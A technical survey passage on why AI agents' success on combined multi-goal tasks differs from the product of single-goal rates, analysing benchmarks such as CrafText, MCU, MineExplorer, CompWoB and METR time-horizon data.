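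Unlike the product, the bounds also hold for averages over many tasks. For example, a benchmark might have one easy pair of goals, each achieved 100 percent of the time, and one hard pair, each achieved 50 percent of the time. The average single-goal rate is 75 percent, and squaring it gives 56 percent. But if the goals are independent, both are achieved 100 percent of the time in the easy pair and 25 percent in the hard one, an average of 62.5 percent. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying within each task before averaging.

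The test is weak for long instructions, since with ten goals at 90 percent the lower bound is zero. A result above the bound also doesn't show that the single-goal rates stayed the same. Scoring each goal separately inside the combined task is more direct. Peng and colleagues describe such a comparison in ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, and 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

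### What moves results above or below the product

Shared prerequisites raise the combined success rate above the product of the individual rates. A stone pickaxe and a stone sword both need stone. If the agent can fail only by not finding enough stone, and it finds enough in 90 percent of episodes, it makes each tool in 90 percent of episodes and both in 90 percent, not 81. Retries can also help, because an agent that fails to find a cow at first may come across one while looking for a zombie.

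Mixing easy and hard episodes has the same effect. If the easy and hard pairs above were two kinds of map for the same two goals, joint success would be 62.5 percent, while squaring the average success rate predicts 56 percent. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on writing responses that satisfy several format rules at once. Every model satisfied all the rules more often than the product of its success rates on the individual rules predicts, by an average of 3 percentage points with two rules and 6 with three. Mixing easy and hard tasks probably explains much of this difference. Xu and colleagues attribute it to some tasks being hard for every rule in them, so that failures cluster.

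Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a much larger excess in *APIFlow-Bench*, where they gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks in simulated web services. Models passed 74 percent of the 20-subtask chains, although the product of the subtasks' own pass rates was only 41 percent. This doesn't mean that chaining made the subtasks easier, because the grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps that something later depends on. Successful runs used a median of 14 calls for 20 subtasks. Chains also give agents fewer chances to fail at reporting a result. In 77 percent of failing runs, the agent had put the system into the correct final state but then failed to report the result properly. The product counts this risk 20 times because each subtask given alone ends with a report, while a chain requires only one.

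Failures can be nearly independent within each model and still look strongly dependent in pooled results. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing short texts under up to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or using an exact number of paragraphs. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was 0.067. With eight constraints, models satisfied 40.7 percent of individual constraints, and 5.7 percent of texts satisfied all eight. If each constraint independently had a 40.7 percent chance of being satisfied, less than 0.1 percent of texts would satisfy all eight (0.407<sup>8</sup>). Most of the difference probably comes from averaging over models whose overall rates range from 16 to 80 percent, and over constraints that vary widely in difficulty.

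Several things can push results below the product of the single-goal success rates. Goals can conflict, as when an agent needs the same piece of iron for a sword and a pickaxe. They can also share a step limit. If two searches take 6,000 steps each and the episode allows 10,000, the agent can finish either search but not both. An early error can also damage later work. In ChainSWE, 318 of 663 failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same systems fixed when they started from correct code.

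Distraction is harder to isolate, because a longer task usually changes other things too. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks identical. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts, remeasured its accuracy on them in fresh runs, and then put several of these unrelated questions into one prompt. When ten science questions shared a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy on each fell by about 7 percentage points. The open models they examined in detail also wrote less reasoning per question. At the median rate of decline, a question in a group of ten would get about 29 percent of the reasoning it gets alone. Questions that needed long reasoning were affected most. Because accuracy on each question fell, multiplying the single-task success rates cannot explain the loss.

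### Four ways to score the same episodes

The task success rate counts an episode as a success only if the agent completes the whole task. The milestone rate is the average share of subgoals completed, including those in failed episodes. A third score is the number of goals the agent completes in a row, starting from the first. The fourth is the success rate on each goal among episodes in which the agent completed all the goals before it.

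These scores can rank agents differently. In the invented data below, two agents each play 100 episodes with the instruction "Drink water, then defeat a zombie, then eat a cow".

| Goals completed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 | 30 |
| Water and zombie only | 0 | 10 |
| Zombie and cow only | 0 | 60 |
| Water only | 20 | 0 |
| None | 30 | 0 |

The same episodes produce these scores:

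| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 50% | 30% |
| Milestone rate | 57% | 77% |
| Goals completed in a row | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Water | 70% | 40% |
| Zombie, given water | 71% | 100% |
| Cow, given water and zombie | 100% | 75% |

Agent A scores higher on task success and goals in a row, but Agent B scores much higher on milestone rate. B usually skips the water and does the rest. A is the better choice for someone who needs the whole instruction fulfilled, but B might be easier to fix.

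In Vasileva's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third of 15 models by the share of texts that satisfied every constraint, but eleventh by the share of individual constraints satisfied. Its failures were probably concentrated in the same texts. It put its answer between the required markers only 47 percent of the time, and when it didn't, the program scored the entire response, so a single formatting mistake could break many constraints at once. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), by contrast, found the same ranking of models by both kinds of score.

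The task success rate counts a near miss and a complete failure the same. The milestone rate can be fairly high even when the agent hardly ever finishes, and it depends on how the designers divide the task. On the complex tasks of *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robotics benchmark, the vision-language-action model π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded 13.5 percent of the time but had a milestone score of 0.44. Even in failed episodes, its milestone score averaged 0.35.

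The number of goals completed in a row depends on which goal comes first. Agent B gets no credit for the 60 episodes in which it skipped the water, although it completed two goals in each. The success rate for each goal among episodes that completed the earlier ones can help locate a failure, but those episodes may have had easier maps. A failure can also appear later than its cause, for example when the agent wastes its iron early and runs short at the last goal. The rates for later goals are also often based on very few episodes. *HospitalBench* (2026) counts how many simulated hospital runs are still going after each of five dependent sub-tasks, and in its first results only two runs completed all five.

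These scores don't show how consistent an agent is, because an agent that averages 50 percent might always solve the same half of the tasks or might solve every task half the time. The robot system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) succeeded at least once on 88 tasks but in all ten test instances on only 11. In APIFlow-Bench, models differed by seven percentage points in the share of tasks they passed at least once in five attempts, but by 44 points in the share they passed all five times.

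### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Episode length is difficult to match between combined tasks and single goals. If the combined task has the same step limit as a single goal, the agent has less time per goal, but a longer limit gives it more chances to retry and more chances to die. Researchers should report which limit they chose and, ideally, try both. They should also measure a task's length by the steps it requires, not the steps an agent takes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that an agent that spends 50 actions repeatedly failing at one simple sub-task is still failing at a short task.

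A longer instruction can lower accuracy even when the amount of work stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. In a follow-up, Zhao lengthened the lists to 48 entries but still asked for only 24 results. This change alone lowered the success rate by 11.5 percentage points, and asking for all 48 results made little further difference. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, asking for more results also caused a clear drop. A fair comparison might therefore involve padding the single-goal instruction with irrelevant text to match the length of the combined one. However, Xu and colleagues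 found no effect from lengthening a conversation from four to ten turns.

One named goal can take more work than five if it has unstated prerequisites, as with the closures in Crafter. To control for this, researchers can compare instructions with matching closures, or start the agent with the prerequisites already done.

The base tasks being compared also have to be similarly difficult. In RoboLab, π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded about 20 percent of the time on tasks with seven subtasks, but never on tasks with slightly fewer or slightly more. The group with seven subtasks consisted mostly of one repetitive task, putting simple cubes and blocks into a bin.

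Some composed tasks may be faulty. Wan and colleagues found that no model passed certain groups of chains, which made up 8 percent of the chain trials. A reference solution passes them, but the instructions might omit something the grader requires. Including these chains lowers the success rate on 20-subtask chains from 74 to 61 percent.

Filtering out impossible combinations can bias the comparison in the other direction. Vasileva's program rejected about 32 percent of four-constraint combinations as incompatible and about 98 percent of twelve-constraint combinations, so the longest instructions contain only compatible constraints. Xu and colleagues keep a task only if a strong model can solve it within eight attempts. On average, the tested models satisfied 33 percent of rules that appeared alone and 40 percent of rules that appeared in pairs. Adding a second rule is unlikely to make the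 first one easier, so the filter probably removed more of the hard rules from the pairs.

### Does the failure rate stay constant through a long task?

The horizon formula has a continuous version that uses time instead of a number of goals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long professionals take to complete a set of software tasks and finds the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord showed that a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time could explain these results. If *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success on a task of length *t* is

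$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

*h* is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 89 percent of ten-minute tasks. Its success rate is at least 99 percent only on tasks of 52 seconds or less.

Ord withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to the data. It replaces *t*/*h* in the formula with (*t*/*h*)<sup>*a*</sup>. When *a* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when *a* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *a* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, the agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed on 35 percent of two-hour tasks, more than a constant rate predicts, but on 79 percent of ten-minute tasks, which is fewer. Its 99 percent limit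 would shrink from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99 percent limits about 20 times as long, so Ord considers estimates at such high reliability very uncertain.

Zhao shows that this evidence cannot establish that the failure rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of three hours and the other half have one of 20 minutes. Overall success is 46 percent at one hour, 32 percent at two and 25 percent at three. Each task's failure rate is constant, but the overall rate falls from 54 percent in the first hour to 30 percent in the second and 22 percent in the third because the hard tasks drop out first.

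Repeated runs can help separate these explanations, because runs of the same task agree more often when some tasks are easy and others are hard. Zhao reports that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent. Using this agreement to correct for differences in difficulty, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the estimates for all five leading models pointed to a rising rate. The newer release gave weaker support for a rising rate, and none when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timing people.

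These estimates depend on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao's arithmetic experiment shows that this assumption can be false. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the success rate falls steeply with length even when the failure rate never rises during a run.

The arithmetic experiment also gives direct evidence that the error rate rises as a run gets longer, since Zhao could check each run halfway. In the first version, the share of 48-step runs with no errors was about 50 percentage points lower than expected if the error rate had stayed the same as in the first 24 steps. When Zhao gave the model the correct halfway result and presented the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to its level in short tasks. This is strong evidence against a constant error rate, but only for two small models doing arithmetic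 without an environment to act in.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, concludes that failure compounds non-linearly with task length, but a constant failure rate would also produce a non-linear decline in success. The review cites METR's finding that models almost always succeed on tasks under about four minutes but succeed less than 10 percent of the time on tasks over about four hours. A constant failure rate with a half-life of one hour would fit those figures, since an agent would succeed on 95 percent of four-minute tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks.

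## Benchmarks in Crafter and Minecraft

Game worlds are convenient for measuring composition gaps because a program can generate thousands of tasks and check most of them automatically. But the main benchmarks in Crafter and Minecraft report only some of the numbers needed to measure these gaps, and their combined tasks usually differ from their single-goal tasks in more than the number of goals.

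### How CrafText builds and checks an instruction

CrafText has three layers: scenarios, goals and instructions. A scenario is a type of task, such as building a square, with some details left open. Filling in those details gives a goal, such as building a two-by-two square of wood. Each goal has five or six instructions that word it differently. The 12 scenarios contain 496 goals and 3,924 instructions.

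Someone who knows the game's rules wrote a checker for each scenario. For the wooden square, the program calls the square checker with wood as the material and a side length of two. GPT-4 wrote the instructions but not the checking logic, so an odd instruction can mislead the agent without changing what counts as success. For example, "Arrange the tables in a square pattern using 9 stone blocks" leaves it unclear whether the square should consist of tables or stone. Volovikova and colleagues name the lack of human-written instructions as the benchmark's main limitation.

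The scenarios fall into four categories. Achievement tasks require one or more of the game's own achievements, and sometimes forbid one. Conditional tasks set an order or a condition, such as "Craft a sword after gathering two stones" and the same instruction with "before". Building tasks require the agent to build lines, squares and crosses. Localization tasks require it to place something relative to a landmark, such as a table two steps to the left of a lake.

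Two test sets measure how well an agent follows instructions that did not appear in training. The Paraphrased set rewords the goals from training, so that "Place a stone one block to the left of the furnace" becomes "Put a stone block just left of the smelter". The New Objects set combines familiar parts in ways not seen in training, as in "Place the furnace four blocks above the stone". For Achievement tasks, it contains new combinations of achievements.

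Volovikova and colleagues trained four policies. PPO-T, the simplest, receives the instruction as a list of numbers and keeps a memory from step to step. PPO-T+ adds a plan from GPT-4. FiLM uses the instruction to adjust each layer of the network that processes the image, so the wording affects which features the network detects. These three learn by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Dynalang instead learns to predict what it will see and read next, and uses those predictions to choose actions.

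The table gives success rates, in percent, on the benchmark's Medium tasks. Each cell lists the results for training instructions, paraphrases and new combinations, in that order.

| Agent | Conditional | Building | Localization | Achievements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T | 15 / 12 / 12 | 25 / 13 / 13 | 33 / 35 / 17 | 55 / 50 / 34 | 40 / 36 / 22 |
| PPO-T+ | 17 / 16 / 20 | 24 / 17 / 17 | 30 / 30 / 19 | 70 / 48 / 43 | 45 / 35 / 28 |
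| FiLM | 7 / 10 / 17 | 38 / 20 / 20 | 29 / 30 / 19 | 76 / 53 / 38 | 43 / 35 / 26 |
| Dynalang | 0 / 0 / 0 | 12 / 9 / 9 | 15 / 13 / 9 | 17 / 10 / 14 | 15 / 5 / 10 |

The Building scores are identical on both test sets for all four agents, which might be a copying error.

The widest gap is between Achievement and Conditional tasks. In training, FiLM succeeded at 76 percent of Achievement tasks and 7 percent of Conditional tasks, while PPO-T succeeded at 55 and 15 percent. One likely reason is that the agent gets the same small extra rewards for game achievements in any order, which encourages it to collect things as soon as it can, even when the instruction is to wait.

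Success also varied with the materials a task involved. Across the benchmark, it averaged 90 percent on tasks that involve trees, 3 percent for water, 2 percent for iron, 1 percent for coal and zero for plants. A Conditional task that starts with collecting coal would therefore be hard even without the condition. FiLM also did better on new Conditional tasks than on the ones it had trained on, probably because the new ones happened to be easier. The low Conditional scores are therefore weak evidence that the agents misunderstand "before" and "after".

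The Building tasks show a similar effect. Agents placed two tables in a line 78 percent of the time, but three tables only 20 percent. They placed four stones in a line 81 percent of the time. A table takes more material than a stone block, so the third table probably requires another trip for wood.

### Single, combined and new achievements

An appendix to the CrafText paper separates single achievements from combinations, and includes three language models with no training in the game:

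| Agent | Single achievements | Combinations from training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T | 78% | 55% | 34% |
| PPO-T+ | 87% | 70% | 43% |
| FiLM | 85% | 76% | 38% |
| Qwen, 32B | 21% | 10% | 7% |
| Mistral, 24B | 21% | 10% | 9% |
| DeepSeek, 32B | 15% | 7% | 6% |

For the trained policies, the last two columns exactly match the Achievements scores in the main results, although the paper attributes one set of figures to Easy tasks and the other to Medium tasks. The main Achievements scores therefore probably cover only combinations.

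The paper doesn't say how many achievements each combination has, and its example, making a table and a stone sword, is redundant because the sword requires a table anyway. If each combination has two achievements, the product baseline is 61 percent for PPO-T, 76 percent for PPO-T+ and 72 percent for FiLM. The first two agents fall about 6 points short of it, and FiLM exceeds it by 4. With three achievements, all three agents would beat the baseline. So for combinations that the agents practised, multiplying the success rates for single goals could account for the whole loss.

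On new combinations, PPO-T's score fell by another 21 points, PPO-T+'s by 27 and FiLM's by 38. The language models, which had not been trained on either set, lost only 1 to 3 points, although their scores were already low. This suggests that the new combinations are not much harder in themselves, and that the trained policies had partly learned particular combinations instead of how to combine goals.

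The GPT-4 plan helped with new combinations, on which PPO-T+, which uses the plan, scored 28 percent in total, against 22 percent for PPO-T. GPT-4 is prompted to write at most five steps of up to five words each, using only names that exist in the game. The policy therefore receives a new request as a list of short steps, most of which it has probably seen in other plans. Five steps are too few to list the eight prerequisites of an iron pickaxe.

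The plan's advantage disappeared when the instructions were paraphrased, with PPO-T+ falling from 45 to 35 percent and PPO-T from 40 to 36. Volovikova and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 writes a noticeably different plan when the wording changes, so the policy receives steps that don't match its training. This is plausible, but FiLM, which has no plan, lost about as much on Achievement tasks (23 points, against 22 for PPO-T+). Part of the reason may be that FiLM and PPO-T+ had both fitted the training instructions more closely than PPO-T.

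CrafText's main results leave out its most complicated instructions. Four "combo" scenarios, all in the Hard set, join tasks of different kinds, such as building a line after collecting something. Each has only five goals out of a possible 625. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows CrafText with a cleaner design. Its instruction set separates single goals from combinations, pairs every training instruction with a paraphrase, and holds back some combinations for testing. The policy receives only the current step of the plan.

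### Single goals with hidden steps

CrafText's agents failed to reach coal and water, but a policy can learn to reach both. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 136 single goals in Craftax-Classic. The agent receives each goal as a code, so it doesn't have to interpret a sentence.

Normally, an agent that sets out to find coal learns only about finding coal, even if it passes a lake on the way. Matthews and colleagues use a network that estimates the value of every action for every goal at once, so each step provides information about all 136 goals. These estimates are rough. A second network, which receives the current goal as an input, learns more precise ones, and the agent combines the two. After a billion steps, about as many as CrafText's PPO agents had, its success rates were:

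| Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hold one to nine pieces of wood | 98–100% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 91% |
| Make a stone sword | 92% |
| Stand next to water | 96% |
| Hold one piece of coal | 98% |
| Hold five pieces of coal | 41% |
| Hold six pieces of coal | 0% |
| Stand next to iron | 95% |
| Hold one piece of iron | 0% |
| Make an iron pickaxe or sword | 0% |

The agent never collects iron, which requires making a stone pickaxe, standing next to iron and taking one more action. When each of the first two steps is the goal, it succeeds 91 and 95 percent of the time, so it would manage both about 86 percent of the time if they were independent. Trouble reading the instruction can't be the cause. The agent probably fails because it gets no reward for making a pickaxe when the goal is iron, so it has to complete the whole sequence by chance before it can learn from it. Training also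 sets only goals that the agent has already reached at least once.

The agent that Naderi and colleagues trained for 100 times as long, with a reward for each achievement along the way, did learn to use iron. So the zero reflects the method and length of training, and is little evidence of what a policy can learn.

*CrafterDojo* (2025) gives more direct evidence about hidden prerequisites by testing agents that follow text instructions in Crafter. The agents start with an empty inventory and rarely complete long sequences when given only the final goal, but the same policy succeeds when a planner gives it one subgoal at a time. For this kind of test, a planner with hand-written rules works as well as a language model because it can also supply the missing steps without changing the policy.

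### Composed tasks in Minecraft Universe

Minecraft offers far more goals than Crafter, but many are hard for a program to check. *MCU*, short for Minecraft Universe (Zheng, Lin et al., 2025), collects 3,452 single-goal tasks, called atomic tasks. For each one, GPT-4o writes game commands that set up a suitable world. For example, an agent that has to mine diamonds starts near diamond ore with an iron pickaxe. The benchmark builds composite tasks by joining atomic ones with "and" or "or", or by removing the starting tools.

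GPT-4o also does the scoring. It first writes criteria for the task, then looks at one in every 30 video frames and scores task progress from 0 to 1. These scores measure partial progress, like a milestone rate, and correlate at 0.78 with ratings from expert players.

In the main experiment, four agents attempted 30 atomic tasks and five composed ones. Several averages in the paper don't match its scores for individual tasks, so the averages below come from the individual scores:

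| Agent | How it receives the task | Atomic tasks | Composed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | a video of someone doing it | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| STEVE-1 | text | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| VPT, trained by imitation | not at all | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| VPT, then trained to find diamonds | not at all | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that composed tasks are harder. However, a VPT agent that receives no instruction has one of the largest drops in performance, so difficulty understanding combined instructions cannot explain that drop. The other VPT agent's performance doesn't drop at all, because its training in finding diamonds also taught it early steps such as making a crafting table, a task on which it scored 0.90.

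Two of the five composed tasks, making a crafting table and mining a diamond "from scratch", have a single stated goal. Each also has an atomic version, in which the agent starts with the materials or tools it needs. STEVE-1 scored the same on both versions of each task, 0.45 for the table and 0.35 for the diamond. Starting from nothing must make a diamond harder to get, but it also adds early steps that can earn the agent partial credit, so average progress doesn't necessarily fall.

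A larger experiment used 90 atomic and 60 composed tasks. STEVE-1 did worse on the composed tasks, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained on short instructions, unlike the longer ones in these tasks. The comparison is hard to interpret because the atomic tasks ran in the benchmark's hard mode, with more distractions, and the composed tasks in its simple mode. The program also picks the parts of each composed task at random, which produces instructions such as "Find smooth red sandstone stairs OR mine yellow banner AND sell yellow dye". Finding only the stairs may or may not fulfill this instruction, depending on how the reader groups the words.

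### MineExplorer's hidden dependency graph

In *MINEEXPLORER*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) start from MCU's atomic tasks but replace the judge with checkers. To try to remove the advantage of knowing Minecraft, they also used Claude Opus 4.6 to filter out tasks that someone who had never played the game couldn't work out how to do. Mining ore was kept, but crafting a piston was removed because its recipe has no real-world equivalent. The filter left 1,497 of 3,382 tasks.

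MineExplorer then combines up to four of these into one task, with a dependency graph that shows which subgoals the agent must complete before others. The agent never sees the graph, and the instruction leaves out some of the steps, such as getting the tool needed to mine an ore. Ju and colleagues count a step as hidden only if the final goal requires it and the instruction doesn't state it, and they exclude trivial steps such as walking to a visible target. They call the number of subgoals the number of hops.

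Each subgoal has a milestone checker, a simple rule that the program tests after every step. One rule checks whether the inventory contains enough of an item, another whether the agent has entered a certain area, and another whether it is near a target and facing it. Human raters compared the checkers' results with videos of Opus 4.6. Their average rating of its performance was about 4 out of 5 when the checkers marked every milestone complete, and less than 3 when the checkers marked none complete.

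The benchmark also gives each task a difficulty score. It lists 14 capabilities, such as noticing where things are, reasoning about causes, and jumping, and marks which ones each subgoal needs. Let *n<sub>cj</sub>* be the number of times capability *c* occurs in subgoal *j* and all of its prerequisites. For a task with *V* subgoals, the difficulty is

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{c,j}n_{cj}^2}{14\,V}}$$

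For example, suppose every subgoal needs the same three capabilities. A task with one subgoal has a difficulty of √(3/14), or 0.46. If a second subgoal depends on the first, each capability occurs once for the first subgoal and twice for the second. The sum is 3 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 15, and the difficulty rises to √(15/28), or 0.73. A chain of three subgoals has a difficulty of 1.00, and a chain of four has a difficulty of 1.27.

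But two independent subgoals score 0.46, the same as one. The formula measures how deep the dependencies go and how many capabilities they involve, but doesn't account for an agent having more chances to fail when it has more goals. It still predicts results fairly well, as most models' success rates fall by around half between the easiest and hardest tasks. Deeper tasks in MineExplorer also have more subgoals, so the drop doesn't show whether depth or the number of subgoals matters.

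To build the tasks, five copies of Opus 4.6 with different roles chose the subgoals, designed the world, wrote the checkers, looked for steps that need knowledge of Minecraft, and checked the structure. Human annotators then rejected 11 percent of the single-subgoal tasks and 34 percent of those with four subgoals, leaving 813 tasks. Without this human review, faulty tasks would have made long tasks look harder than they are. When a single copy of the model built the tasks, annotators rejected 73 percent of those with four subgoals.

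### How much of the drop is multiplication?

Opus 4.6 had the best results of the 18 models that Ju and colleagues tested. The table compares its success rates with two baselines. One is calculated by multiplying its success rate on single-subgoal tasks, and the other by multiplying its milestone rate within the combined tasks.

| Subgoals | Tasks | Task success rate | Product of single-task rates | Milestone rate | Product of milestone rates |
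|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 77.7% | – | 77.7% | – |
| 2 | 254 | 32.7% | 60% | 56.7% | 32% |
| 3 | 145 | 20.7% | 47% | 55.4% | 17% |
| 4 | 154 | 12.3% | 36% | 53.4% | 8% |

Success falls by 65 percentage points from one subgoal to four. Multiplying the single-subgoal success rates would account for 41 of those points. The other 24 are the composition gap against the product baseline, and are accompanied by a lower success rate on each subgoal (the milestone rate). From one subgoal to two, success falls by 45 points, and multiplication accounts for only 17. Multiplying the lower milestone rates instead gives results close to the actual success rates, though a few points too low for three and four subgoals.

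However, a lower milestone rate doesn't prove that each subgoal became harder, because some subgoals depend on others. Suppose an agent must complete four subgoals in order and completes each one it reaches 77.7 percent of the time. It would complete the first in 78 percent of episodes, the second in 60 percent, the third in 47 percent and the fourth in 36 percent. The average is 55 percent, close to Opus 4.6's 53 percent.

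This imaginary agent finishes 36 percent of its tasks, whereas Opus 4.6 finished 12 percent. In a strict chain, most of Opus 4.6's failures must therefore have come near the end. The real graphs can branch, so this is only one possible explanation. Success rates for each position in the graph would help show whether it is correct.

The single-subgoal tasks are separate tasks rather than individual subgoals taken from the longer ones. Their goals tend to be close to what the agent can already see. The longer tasks add hidden prerequisites as well as more goals, so an agent may fail because it doesn't identify a tool it needs. The gap of 24 to 28 points therefore reflects both the difficulty of combining goals and the difficulty of working out what they require.

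Most of the weaker models show a much smaller gap. GPT-5.4 completed 40.4 percent of single-subgoal tasks, which predicts 16, 7 and 3 percent for tasks with two, three and four subgoals. It completed 10, 8 and 3 percent, and its milestone rate was no lower in the longer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second-best model, has a gap more like that of Opus 4.6. It completed 74 percent of single-subgoal tasks and 29, 15 and 8 percent of the longer ones, against predictions of 55, 41 and 30 percent.

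One explanation is that the two strongest models solve many single-subgoal tasks that the others fail, but still struggle with hidden steps. Variation between tasks could also raise the weaker models' results above what multiplication predicts. In any case, the counts are small. GPT-5.4's 3 percent on four subgoals is four tasks out of 154.

### Time, memory and types of failure

Each MineExplorer episode lasts 1,800 steps, or three minutes of game time, however many subgoals the task has. More time probably wouldn't help much. When Opus 4.6 completed a task, it took an average of 51 steps with one subgoal and 107 with several. In most of its failures, it had well over a thousand steps left and still didn't find a solution. This evidence comes from step counts, not from runs with a longer limit, so some late successes remain possible.

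Memory had a clearer effect. With only the latest image, Opus 4.6 completed 23 percent of all tasks. With the last 10 images it completed 41 percent, and increasing that to 20 made almost no difference. With 50 images the completion rate fell to 38 percent, perhaps because old images distracted the model from the current situation. These figures combine short and long tasks, so they don't show whether memory matters more when there are several goals.

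Human annotators also sorted Opus 4.6's failed milestones into six types. Navigation failures were the most common, and failures to gather resources were also a substantial share. Mistakes in carrying out an action and in identifying the goal each made up about 10 percent. If these labels are right, Opus 4.6 usually identified the right target but couldn't reach it.

But the label describes the failure the annotator saw, which may not be the agent's first mistake. In one example, the agent had to mine coal and then trade with a villager for an iron helmet. It tried to mine the coal about two seconds into the episode, failed to collect it, walked away and got lost. The video ends with a navigation failure, but the agent would not have needed to wander if it had noticed that it still had no coal. One early mistake can also cause the agent to miss several milestones.

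Ju and colleagues draw a different conclusion from another set of scores, arguing that models perceive the world better than they reason about it. On the longer tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 59 percent for perception, 57 percent for action and 52 percent for reasoning. However, these scores don't measure the three abilities separately. The agent gets credit for every capability on a milestone's list when it reaches that milestone, and for none of them when it fails. The lower reasoning score shows that the agent completed a smaller share of the milestones that need reasoning, and those milestones may be harder for other reasons.

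### Tests with newer models

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in MineExplorer. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Minecraft tasks from a later version of MCU, which uses milestones for scoring. Its experiments compare agents that keep a lasting memory with agents that don't. Each result is an average over only three random seeds because long runs with these models are expensive. The experiments don't compare long tasks with their parts, so they don't measure a composition gap.

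BabyAI, a simpler grid world, gives a hint of what remains difficult. In it, an agent follows short instructions, such as fetching an object. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) considers five types of BabyAI task for a language-model agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The agent already does so well on four of them that they leave no room to measure improvement, so the paper keeps only the fifth for its experiments. In that task, the agent must pick up one object and then go to another.

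## Benchmarks that join web and device tasks

MineExplorer's long tasks have hidden prerequisites as well as more goals, so its results mix two kinds of difficulty. Benchmarks for websites, phones and desktop computers can come closer to isolating the effect of combining goals. They join tasks that an agent can already do into one instruction, then test the agent without showing it any examples of the combined task.

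### CompWoB's joined web pages

*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) uses this design in the CompWoB benchmark. Its base tasks come from MiniWoB, a 2017 collection of about 100 very small web pages. Each page has one task, such as ticking some boxes, logging in or closing a pop-up window.

CompWoB has 50 combined tasks, each made from two to eight base tasks. In most, the parts share one page and the instruction links them with "and then", as in "Select yE, and then enter 'Juan' into the text field and press Submit". In five tasks, the agent moves from one page to another, for example from a login form to an email inbox. An episode succeeds only if the agent completes every part in the order given.

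The tests covered prompted and fine-tuned agents. Prompted agents are language models given a few worked examples of base tasks in their prompts. One prompted agent, RCI, writes a plan, criticises and revises it, and then adapts each action to the page. Another, AdaPlanner, writes its plan as a Python program and rewrites the remaining part when something goes wrong. A third, Synapse, first translates the page or the instruction into simpler text, using settings chosen separately for each base task. The fine-tuned agents are built on language models with up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on demonstrations of base tasks, but not combined ones. The best of them, HTML-T5++, was trained on 282,000 demonstrations, in which Furuta and colleagues had reduced the share of easy tasks.

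| Agent | Base tasks | "A and then B" | "B after A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agents with GPT-3.5, average | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| RCI with GPT-4 | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuned agents, average | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| HTML-T5++ | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |

Prompted agents did better than fine-tuned ones on the base tasks but much worse on the combinations. These gaps are unadjusted, however, and the base averages include some hard tasks that never appear in CompWoB, which mostly combines easy ones.

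The comparison is fairer for HTML-T5++ because the appendix lists the agent's success rate on each base task. The rate rounds to 100 percent on every easy base task listed, so the product baseline is also about 100 percent, even for eight tasks. The next table compares its results with those of RCI with GPT-4, which has no comparable list of base rates. The figure for three easy tasks is calculated from the overall average.

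| Type of combination | Tasks | Product baseline, HTML-T5++ | HTML-T5++ | RCI with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two easy tasks | 20 | 100% | 74% | 72% |
| Three easy tasks | 10 | 100% | about 50% | 57% |
| Four to eight easy tasks | 5 | 100% | 40–50% | 58% |
| Easy tasks with a change of page | 5 | 100% | 70% | 12% |
| One easy and one medium task | 10 | 99% | 51% | 45% |

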